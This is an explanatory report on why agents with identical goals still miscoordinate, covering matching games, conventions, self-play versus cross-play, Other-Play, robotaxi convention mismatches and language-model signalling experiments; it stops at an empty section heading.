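# Why perfectly shared goals still leave humans and AI systems miscoordinating

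## What a shared goal leaves undecided

Two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and both want to get past. One steps to her right and the other steps to his left. Because they face opposite ways, this puts them on the same side, and they still block each other. They share a goal, but they can achieve it either by both stepping right or by both stepping left, and each has picked a different option.

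In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this is a coordination problem. Philosophers and economists have used such problems since the 1960s to explain customs, money and language. AI researchers began studying them more recently, when they started building systems that have to work with people and other systems their designers had never encountered.

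### The matching game

The corridor can be described as a small game. Each walker chooses Left or Right, from their own point of view, before seeing what the other does. If the choices match, the two pass and each gets a payoff of 1; otherwise, each gets 0. Each cell in the table lists the first walker's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second walker: Left | Second walker: Right |
|---|---|---|
| First walker: Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
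| First walker: Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), has the same table for two drivers in a country without traffic rules. This is a common-payoff game, in which any two players *i* and *j* receive the same payoff for every combination of actions *a*, *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) = *u<sub>j</sub>*(*a*), so nobody can gain at anybody else's expense.

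A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it can observe. In a card game, it covers every hand and every sequence of earlier moves. The corridor has only one situation, so each walker's policy is just a probability of going right, *p* for the first walker and *q* for the second. The chance that they match, which is also each walker's expected payoff, is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

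A best response is a policy that does best against a given policy of the partner. If the second walker goes right with probability *q*, the first walker earns *q* on average by going right and 1 − *q* by going left, so right is the best response when *q* is above one half and left is when *q* is below. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The matching game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where both walkers go left and one where both go right, and the walkers earn 1 in either.

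In a third, worse equilibrium, both walkers flip coins. They both go right a quarter of the time and both go left a quarter of the time, so they earn one half on average. Every policy earns exactly one half against a partner who flips a coin, so neither walker can do better by switching alone. They would do better if they switched to Right together.

Better reasoning does not obviously help, because swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout the table changes nothing. Any argument for going right that rests on the payoffs alone is therefore an equally good argument for going left. Two strangers who reason in the same way from the table alone have a one-in-two chance of matching, and with *n* equally good options the chance is one in *n*. To do better, they need something that the payoffs do not contain, such as a message beforehand, a custom, or a focal point (an option that stands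 out to both of them for some other reason).

### The same goal, or merely a similar one

Miscoordination means falling short of the best joint outcome despite sharing an objective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines it this way and measures it by how far the agents fall below the optimum. For the coin-flipping walkers, the shortfall is one half. The measure makes sense only because everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order, so there is no dispute about the optimum. Where interests differ, there may be several outcomes that can't be improved for one party without hurting another, and no neutral way to choose between them. Hammond and colleagues call failures of cooperation in that setting "conflict" and treat them separately.

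"The same objective" therefore has to be taken strictly. Two people who each want the same prize might describe their goals in identical words, but their goals are only symmetric, because each ranks highest the outcome the other ranks lowest. Two members of a team that wins or loses the prize together have identical goals, and only they can miscoordinate in this sense. Hammond and colleagues concede that humans rarely meet this standard. Two players on one side both want to win, for example, but each may also want to be the one who scores. AI systems can meet it more easily, since a designer can give two of them exactly the same objective. Some other cases come close enough, such as two self-driving cars on one road, which lose far more from a collision than either could gain by risky overtaking.

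The same report predicts that miscoordination will become less of a problem in the long run, as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. It also points to an easy remedy, in which one agent announces what it will do and the others fit in with it. Because they all have identical preferences, the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to disobey. In the corridor, saying "I'll go right" is enough. But this remedy takes time and a communication channel, and Hammond and colleagues add that agents must also recognise when there is something to settle and connect the words to the same actions. How often those conditions hold is an empirical question.

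### Convention and common knowledge

In practice people in corridors seldom talk or flip coins. They keep to the side that people around them keep to. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such habits in his 1969 book *Convention*. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, keeping right is a convention among the people who use a building if five things are true, and are common knowledge among them, whenever two of those people meet:

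1. everyone keeps right;
2. everyone expects everyone else to keep right;
3. they all have roughly the same preferences about who steps where;
4. each prefers that everyone keep right, provided that all the others do, or all but one;
5. each would prefer that everyone keep left, if all or all but one were keeping left.

Lewis later relaxed the account to allow occasional exceptions. At an equilibrium, I have no wish to change my own action. The fourth condition is stronger, because it requires that I also have no wish for you to change yours. The fifth makes the convention arbitrary, because another rule would also have worked. More loosely, a convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, where a different one would have served as well or nearly so.

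Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It is not enough for each person to know it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else has heard. When one of them mentions it aloud, no one learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know too.

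When two people step aside for each other in a corridor, each person's choice depends on a forecast of the other's, which itself depends on a forecast. The same encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a department store with four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident that Liz will, and she will go there only if she is confident that he will. So Robert needs to be confident that she is confident about him, she needs the same about him, and so on without end. Common knowledge that both are heading for the second floor would settle the matter at every level at once, but common knowledge that both want to meet would not, since that is equally true of all four floors. They may therefore fail to find each other, however public their shared goal is.

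Philosophers have attacked almost every part of Lewis's definition, including the demand for common knowledge, which Ken Binmore and Richard Moore both reject. Tyler Burge's objection matters most for AI. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that their language is the only possible one. They know of no alternative, so they fail Lewis's test, but their language still seems to be conventional. Burge concluded that the arbitrariness lies in the situation and its history, and that participants need not be aware of it. This fits trained AI agents rather well, because an agent can learn to keep right without representing either the option of keeping left or what others expect, and it will still collide with a partner who keeps left.

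### Why chess is different

AI systems became superhuman at chess, Go and poker largely by playing against themselves, without needing to share any customs with their opponents. The two-player forms of these games are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Matching Pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player takes both, and otherwise the second player does. Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by showing heads exactly half the time, so the value of the game is 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. At any equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is the most they can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

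It follows that the two players need not agree on an equilibrium. Suppose a zero-sum game has several, and its value to the first player is *v*. The first player takes a policy from one equilibrium, which guarantees at least *v*. The second player takes a policy from another, which holds the first player to at most *v*. Put together, the two policies yield exactly *v*, and neither player can gain by changing. Optimal policies are interchangeable, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out in explaining why training by self-play works for such games. A designer can find one good policy alone and never ask which one the opponent has found. (The guarantee is only a floor. Against a weak opponent some other policy might win more.)

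In the corridor, combining policies from different equilibria can fail. If one walker takes "go right" from the equilibrium in which both go right, and the other takes "go left" from the equilibrium in which both go left, together they earn 0, the worst result in the table, even though each policy is half of a perfect solution. A walker who goes right with probability *p* is guaranteed, on average, the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, whatever the partner does. This guarantee is largest when *p* is one half, so the coin flip is the safe policy here, as it is in Matching Pennies. It gives up nothing against a competent opponent in Matching Pennies, but in the corridor it gives up half of what two coordinated walkers would get.

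### Testing agents with partners

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself as partners. Training adjusts all the copies together, so they can settle on any convention that scores well. In the matching game, one training run might end with both copies going right and another with both going left, and both runs would get a perfect score of 1.

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners from outside its own training, often agents from a separate run of the same procedure. If half the runs end on Left and half on Right, agents from different runs match half the time, so the average score drops from perfect to one half. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes how self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together.

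Zero-shot coordination means succeeding with a partner at the first meeting, with no prior agreement or practice together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which learning method separate AI designers should all adopt if they cannot compare the policies their agents learn but want those agents to do well when they meet.

Ad hoc teamwork means joining teammates whose behaviour you did not design and adapting to them during the task. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set it as a challenge for the field and illustrated it with a cyclist who is badly hurt in a fall in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help. They all want only for the victim to survive, but they do not all speak the same language, and none of them knows who has a phone or who has learned first aid.

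Researchers disagree about how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. For Hu and colleagues, an agent in the pure zero-shot setting has no time to adjust its policy but may assume that its partner was also built for first meetings, whereas an ad hoc teammate has time to learn but must cope with any partner. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, instead treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Ad hoc teammates in general may also have their own aims, provided these do not conflict with the shared task. The assumption about partners seems the more important difference when people are involved. People have not been optimised for meeting robots, so success among agents built for first meetings is only indirect evidence of success with people. *The Collaboration Gap*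 (2025) extended ad hoc teamwork to language models, which can talk to their partners in ordinary language but have no agreed protocol.

### What value alignment means here

In this report, value alignment means that an AI system pursues the objective of the people it serves. An aligned system may not know every detail of that objective, so it may still have to find out what they want.

Whether any real system is aligned in this sense is a hard question, but the cases that follow assume that the systems in them are. They also leave out the clashes that arise when loyal systems serve people with opposed interests. The assumption is generous, but it means that if two parties with the same objective still fail, the cause must be something other than their goals. A delivery robot in the corridor whose only objective is that both it and the person get past faces the payoffs in the table. It will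 pass a stranger half the time unless it can tell which side people in that building keep to.

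## On the road: drivers who follow different rules

Traffic resembles the corridor, but the consequences are worse. Drivers keep right in the United States and left in India. Almost every driver knows which side to use, so in practice the trouble comes from smaller rules, such as which way to pull over for an ambulance or who goes first at a junction.

### Two ways to make room for an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues tested the ambulance case with language models. They fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training each one further on a set of examples. One set taught the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other taught pulling over to the left, a rule the researchers took from Indian practice. A stronger model, GPT-4, wrote the examples, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

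Each simulation put the two models on a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up from behind. A version of GPT-4 that can process images described the scene to both models, and each replied with an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A run counted as a failure if the two actions conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The models with opposite training failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while a pair of untuned GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

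Each tuned model had learned a rule that works well among drivers who share it. The untuned pair probably did well because two copies of one model tend to have the same default, which makes that test close to self-play. Testing two copies tuned on the same country's rule would have been a useful comparison. Without it, some of the failures might have happened because fine-tuning made the models worse drivers in general, although Hammond and colleagues report that the differently tuned pair often conflicted over which side to take.

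A high failure rate is also unsurprising when researchers have trained two models to disagree. No human driver took part, and the models picked from a short list of moves, whereas a real driver can see the other car start to drift left and correct for it. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and warn that it may not reflect driving with complex sensors and continuous control. The age of GPT-3.5 seems a less serious limitation. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on small coordination games, and the models still settled on incompatible conventions although nobody had trained them to differ.

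### Who goes first

At a junction, one driver must go while the other waits. Suppose two cars arrive together and each goes with probability *p*, independently of the other. The chance that exactly one goes is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Running the same software does not help by itself, since two identical cars in mirror-image positions will make the same choice or go with the same probability. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo robotaxis failing to coordinate with each other as a real example. Traffic rules avoid this problem by relying on a difference both drivers can see, such as which car arrived first.

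At an American four-way stop, drivers go in order of arrival. When cars arrive at nearly the same time, as they often do, drivers claim a turn by creeping forward. According to a New York Times report quoted in The Week, an early self-driving car from the Google project that became Waymo could not get through a four-way stop in a 2009 test because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. Nothing in that account suggests that the car failed to detect the others. It followed the written rule while they followed a looser one, which makes this about as clear a convention mismatch as real traffic offers.

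By 2015 Google was making its cars creep at stop signs too, because creeping signals something to other drivers (Fortune, 2015). Fortune also reported that human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of the project's 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars drove too cautiously.

More recent evidence is harder to classify. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, filmed self-driving cars in American cities. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he describes cars that stop at a four-way intersection and take a very long time to decide. Sometimes they then set off at the same moment as another car and stop again, and the human drivers can't tell whether they are going. An earlier study by Brown and two colleagues used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). Such film shows how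 a hesitation unfolds but is a poor guide to how often it happens, since people tend to post unusual moments. It also doesn't show why a car pauses for so long, which might be because it has no rule for the other drivers' signals or because its prediction software is slow or uncertain.

Waymo has since changed how its cars behave. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive", and they will now cross a double line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* relays reports of Waymos at four-way junctions accelerating alongside neighbouring cars instead of waiting their turn. These reports are anecdotes, but Waymo told reporters that the changes were needed to expand in San Francisco. That explanation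 suggests that the old rules suited the city's traffic poorly, not that the cars had been malfunctioning.

Some people have adapted to the robotaxis instead. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs even when it is not her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. In a sense the two cars coordinate well, but she saves time by delaying the robotaxi's passenger, so this is partly a conflict of interest.

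These frictions have not made robotaxis more dangerous than human drivers overall. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. But crash counts leave out hesitation and blocked lanes, which probably account for much of the disruption that mismatched conventions cause.

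### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis began to stall at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure appears to count stops rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports that Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages and that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area.

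At least 63 times, according to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve a car manually. Robotaxis also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo had been vaguer in January, when its representative told state regulators of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

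Waymo's robotaxis had a rule for dark signals, so a missing convention doesn't explain why some of them stopped. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote worker for confirmation before it proceeds. With so many signals out at once, these requests piled up, and some cars stood in the road until an answer came. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, and the head of the city's emergency department said one of her staff had spent 53 minutes on hold to the company's hotline.

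Waymo has an interest in this version of events, but outside experts also attribute the episode to causes other than a convention mismatch. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, emphasizes design more. He argues that the jams show why the industry's standard for automated driving needs a minimum requirement for the state a car falls back to when it cannot continue.

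Convention probably played a smaller part. A four-way stop works only if drivers take their turns promptly. When a car waits for remote approval on its turn, the other drivers have no rule for what to do next. A Waymo manager told the March hearing that the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals had contributed to the trouble. The company has since updated its software to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they cross more decisively.

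### Learning the local rule from a few observations

Engineers can program a car to creep forward at stop signs once they notice that it matters, but they may not notice every such habit. Training cars by self-play in a simulator does not solve the problem either. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the lines from the cars changed who yielded in only one encounter. The training did not penalize crossing a give-way line, and the cars had found some other way to settle who goes first. This works between copies of the same system, but a car would often pull out in front of a person driving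 on the main road.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) proposed a remedy in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They assume that an agent will join a group whose members already follow some equilibrium. The designer has a simulator and a small set of observations of the group, each recording a situation and the action a member took in it. Ideally, the designer would list every equilibrium of the game and pick the one that makes these observations most likely, but any complicated game has far too many to list.

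Instead, they let self-play search for an equilibrium and use the observations to steer it. The designer simulates the whole group, and training adjusts each simulated agent *i* to increase

*R<sub>i</sub>* + *λ* Σ log *π<sub>i</sub>*(*a* | *s*).

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's expected reward when it plays with the other simulated agents, as in ordinary self-play. The sum runs over the observations for that agent, and *π<sub>i</sub>*(*a* | *s*) is the probability its policy gives to the observed action *a* in situation *s*. The objective therefore heavily penalises an agent whose policy makes the observed behaviour very unlikely. *λ* sets the weight of the sum relative to reward, and was 1 in the experiments. After training, the designer takes one agent out of the simulation and places it in the real group.

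In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, ten agents move around a grid and can see only what is near them. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal, and then gets a new goal. It loses 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers first ran ordinary self-play 20 times. In some runs the agents learned to drive on the left and in others on the right, and an agent from a left-driving run scored badly among nine right-driving ones. They then trained new agents with observations of the group they would join. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for a newcomer to learn the group's convention and score nearly as well as an agent that had trained with the group from the start. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 observations did not become a competent driver.

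Two observations can be enough because the agent needs them only to work out whether to drive on the left or the right. It can learn the rest, such as how to steer round a wall or reach a goal, from the reward. Imitation fails because it has to learn those skills from the same two observations. Suppose, for illustration, that an observed move is nine times as likely under one convention as under the other. Two such moves then favour that convention by 81 to 1. Choosing among more conventions takes more data. In a language game from the same paper, a speaker has 20 symbols to name three landmarks, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes.

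The observations also have to influence where training ends up. Suppose ten simulated walkers each switch to whichever side most of the others are using. If four start on the right and six on the left, they will all end up on the left. If observations of the real group move two of the left-walkers to the right at the start, the majority is now on the right and everyone ends up there. The starting points that lead to a given equilibrium are called its basin of attraction. Lerer and Peysakhovich studied a class of two-player games in which the reward for following a convention rises as the partner follows it more closely. They proved that, in these games, starting from the observed actions never shrinks the basin of the group's convention and that a suitable observation enlarges it.

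However, forcing agents to copy the observations throughout training can backfire. If five agents each earn a point for every other agent they match, and one of them must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them would gain by switching alone. It is safer to reduce *λ* to zero as training proceeds, although keeping it constant caused no trouble in the experiments.

The group in the traffic game was made up of other simulated agents. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) instead used recordings of real traffic in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained a model to imitate a small sample of human driving, then ran self-play with a penalty for departing from that model's choices. To test the result, they put one trained car among replays of recorded human drivers and counted the collisions it caused.

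| Training method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Imitation alone | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation alone | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

Some of the improvement may come from slower driving, which could prevent collisions even if the cars learned no conventions. Cars trained by self-play alone drove very fast, finishing in 38 time steps on average, against 64 for the cars trained with human data. The replayed drivers also could not react, which put any car that relied on others to brake at a disadvantage. On the 200 most difficult scenarios, the rate for cars trained with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

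A system that learns from observed drivers also learns their illegal habits. A test version of Tesla's driver-assistance system used to roll through stop signs, as many American drivers do, until the federal safety regulator intervened and the cars began to stop fully. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one Tesla user described the rolling stop as normal in some places and found the full stop less natural. Another said the full stops held up traffic and reported now using the system less.

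## Levers and a light bulb: small games with no agreed answer

A newcomer to traffic can learn which side to drive on by watching other drivers, but two strangers playing a game together for the first time may have no past behavior to learn from. Each has to work out what the other is likely to do from the rules alone. Researchers study this in games small enough to solve by hand, so they know what a sensible player would do and can check whether AI systems do it.

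### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues devised a lever game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players who pull different levers get nothing.

Self-play ends with both copies pulling the same 1-point lever, but which of the nine they settle on is random. If one agent has learned to pull lever 3, an agent from a separate run will have learned the same lever about one time in nine. Such pairs average 0.11 points, although each agent scored a perfect 1 in training.

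The 0.9 lever looks like the worst choice, but it is the only one that two strangers can both single out. Suppose both players follow the same rule: pull the 0.9 lever with probability *q*, and otherwise pull one of the other nine at random. Their expected score is

0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9.

If both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise pick at random among the nine levers that pay 1, their average payoff is 0.11 when *q* is 0, 0.9 when *q* is 1, and less than 0.9 for every value in between. A player doesn't need to be confident that the partner has worked this out. If *q* is the partner's probability of pulling the 0.9 lever, pulling it earns 0.9*q* on average and pulling any particular one of the others earns (1 − *q*)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better once *q* is above about 11%.

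Self-play never reaches this answer, because two copies that train together can always do better with a 1-point lever. Johannes Treutlein and three colleagues point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that practising with a wide range of self-play partners doesn't help either. Those partners are spread over the nine 1-point levers, so the best response to them is to pull one of the nine without knowing whether it will match.

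### Training with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, keeps the self-play setup but shuffles the partner's labels using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of renaming the situations, observations and actions that leaves the rewards, the effects of each action and what the players can see unchanged. The lever game has 9! = 362,880 symmetries, because the nine 1-point levers can be reshuffled in any order. Swapping the 0.9 lever with one of them is not a symmetry, because it would change the rewards.

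Ordinary self-play maximises *J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>), the expected score when the first player uses policy *π*<sub>1</sub> and the second uses *π*<sub>2</sub>. Other-Play maximises

*J*<sub>OP</sub>(*π*) = E<sub>*φ*∼Φ</sub>[*J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *φ*(*π*<sub>2</sub>))].

Here Φ is the set of symmetries, *φ* is one of them drawn at random, and *φ*(*π*<sub>2</sub>) is the second player's policy after the renaming. In practice, each agent gets its own random shuffling of the labels at the start of every training game. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" has a partner whose lever 3 could be any of the nine, so it scores 1/9 on average. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 under every shuffling. When Hu and colleagues ran both methods, the Other-Play agents pulled the 0.9 lever both in training and with partners from other runs, while self-play agents from different runs failed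 to match.

Other-Play assumes that designers know the symmetries of their game, which is easy with ten levers but can be very hard in a complicated game. It also assumes that labels are useless for coordination, so it deliberately ignores cues such as position, even though two people in front of a real row of levers might both pull the one on the far left. Both designers also have to adopt the method. If an Other-Play agent meets a self-play agent in the lever game, it will always pull the 0.9 lever while its partner pulls one of the others, and they will score 0.

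Other-Play also doesn't help when a game has no odd one out. In the corridor, a partner with shuffled labels goes right half the time whatever its original policy was, so every policy scores one half. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. The cards differ only in colour and position, and the training shuffles both. Their solution imitates the way people follow each other's gaze. Each agent sees which part of the scene its partner's neural network was attending to a moment earlier, and the pair have seven rounds to converge before they choose privately. Separately trained agents did better with this signal than without it, but the signal is a communication channel, which the lever game does not allow.

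### Repeat or switch?

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) shows how players with identical preferences can use precedents as focal points when they repeat a coordination game. In a game with two identical levers, the players pull at random until they match. The chance that they still have not matched after *n* rounds is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 3% after five. The first match breaks the symmetry, because one lever is now the one they both pulled last time.

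Unfortunately, the other lever is now special too, because neither player pulled it. Haller and Crawford mention that the players could stay coordinated either by repeating their choice every round or by switching together every round. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that rational players have no basis for choosing between these options without a further convention. A longer record of success does not strictly solve this, since any finite series of moves fits many rules that prescribe different next moves.

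Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, made the point with a game that lasts only two rounds. Suppose each match pays 1 and the players choose at random in the first round, which earns them one half on average. If they miss, they choose at random again. If they match, each follows a personal rule, either "repeat" or "switch". Two players with the same rule then match for certain, and two players with different rules are certain to miss. Their expected totals over both rounds are:

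| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| Player repeats | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Player switches | 0.75 | 1.25 |

This is the corridor problem again, except that the players now have to coordinate on a rule instead of a move. Players who pick their rule by tossing a coin average 1 point, the same as they would have earned by ignoring the first round.

Bhaskar's main result is that a small conflict of interest can help people coordinate. Suppose a phone call drops twice, and each person would slightly prefer the other to ring back. If whoever rings back the first time must also do so the second time, each has a reason to wait for the other to ring first, and they will more often fail to reconnect. Taking turns weakens that reason, so it is the better rule for both, and two people looking for the best rule can both find it. If neither minds who rings, the two rules are equally good,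 and the two people have no basis for choosing the same one.

Other-Play produces the same tie. Treutlein and colleagues tried it on almost the same two-round game, except that players lost 1 point for a miss. The shuffled labels stay fixed for the whole game, so an agent can still tell which lever it pulled before, and both "repeat" and "switch" get the highest possible Other-Play score. Agents learned "repeat" in some training runs and "switch" in others, and agents from different runs often clashed. Hu and colleagues had offered a proof that designers can do no better than to all use Other-Play, but they assumed that the method has a single best answer.

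Treutlein and colleagues formalized the problem as label-free coordination. Each designer receives the same game, but with its players, states, actions and observations randomly renamed, and trains a team of agents on that version. One agent from each team then joins a new group to play the original game. The task is to find the training algorithm that gives the highest average score if every designer uses it.

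Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play solves this problem once it can break ties. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that a shared scoring function ranks highest. In their experiments, the scoring function was a neural network with fixed random weights, and choosing among up to 32 policies brought the scores close to the maximum. But this works only because all the designers have copied the same arbitrary ranking, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such prior agreement. They concluded that the formal problem was the wrong one, and suggested that designers should be free to share general ideas, such as a preference for simple rules, but not code, settings or random seeds. They admit that the line between the two is vague.

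### The light and the wall

In the lever game, the players have no way to communicate. In Cat and Dog, one player can send a signal, but the two haven't agreed what it means. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob is on the other side of a wall. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice loses points. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, or end the game at once and win 1 point. Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess. A correct guess wins 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining wins half a point. Alice and Bob share all gains and losses.

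Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice uses the light instead, and Bob reads it correctly with probability *q*, they can expect

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

"On" could mean cat or dog, and either code would work perfectly if both players used it. The expected score from signalling is more than 5 only if *q*, the chance that they use the same code, is above 75%. Between strangers with no reason to favour one code, *q* is one half and the expected score is 0, so even ending the game would be better.

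One code must be much more popular than the other before Alice should rely on it. If a share *s* of players use one code and the rest use the opposite one, two random players have the same code with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)², which exceeds 75% only when *s* is above about 85%. Once Alice has sent a signal, Bob can no longer get the wall removed. Guessing then beats his half point whenever *q* is above 52.5%, so he should act even on a fairly weak hunch that Alice should not have relied on.

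### Two codes, both "natural"

Hayler and colleagues gave language models Cat and Dog and several other small games. They tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules and picks each move on its turn. A code agent writes a program in advance for both roles, Alice and Bob, and the researchers then pair one program's Alice with another's Bob. The researchers told the models that their partners would come from elsewhere and asked for policies that would work well with them.

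In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that neither code, "on" for cat or "on" for dog, was inherently better and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It then chose "on" for cat, reasoning that turning on the light is an action and the cat is the first option. GPT-5.2 described the light as an active warning and concluded that "on" naturally meant dog, without considering the option of declining to guess.

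Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. Other models had no usable code. Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times and found that Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, came closest to the sensible policy. They removed the wall when playing Alice, and when playing Bob they declined to guess if they had only the light.

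Rewording the game changed how the models played, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Replacing "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light made the GPT models remove the wall more often, and Qwen3-14B and OLMo less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game immediately when playing as Alice. This instability could matter in practice, because two developers' agents could easily meet on a website that each reads in a different language.

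The researchers also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This should make signalling safer, because a model with a consistent habit could expect its copy to share it. The models played as if one code were obvious, but most had no such habit. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light regardless of the animal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo, which had removed the wall over 95% of the time when they saw a dog, now did so about half the time.

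Code agents often tried to find a code by ordering the options. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", which pairs the cat with "on". Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs the cat with "off". Alphabetical order also varies between languages, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

### More reasoning and newer models

It would be natural to expect these failures to disappear as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. With more reasoning, the small model GPT-5 mini did worse. Its average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often invented a shared code and assumed that its partner would use it. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores were too noisy to show a clear trend. Among three newer models, extra reasoning made Alice more likely to remove the wall, though by very different amounts:

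| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than GPT-5.2 but removes the wall far less often. Gemini changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro signalled, but in a later test Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in every game it played as Alice.

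Removing the wall is the right choice only if Alice has no good reason to expect a shared code. A model that mostly worked with copies of itself could reasonably signal if all the copies used the same code. Grok 4.5 showed no sign of such a code, averaging 0 points with a copy of itself, though over only five games. The experiments do not show exactly where the reasoning goes wrong. A model may miss that there is no agreed code, or it may notice this and still misjudge how its partner will read the light. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning looks more like the second.

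### When words offer a second answer

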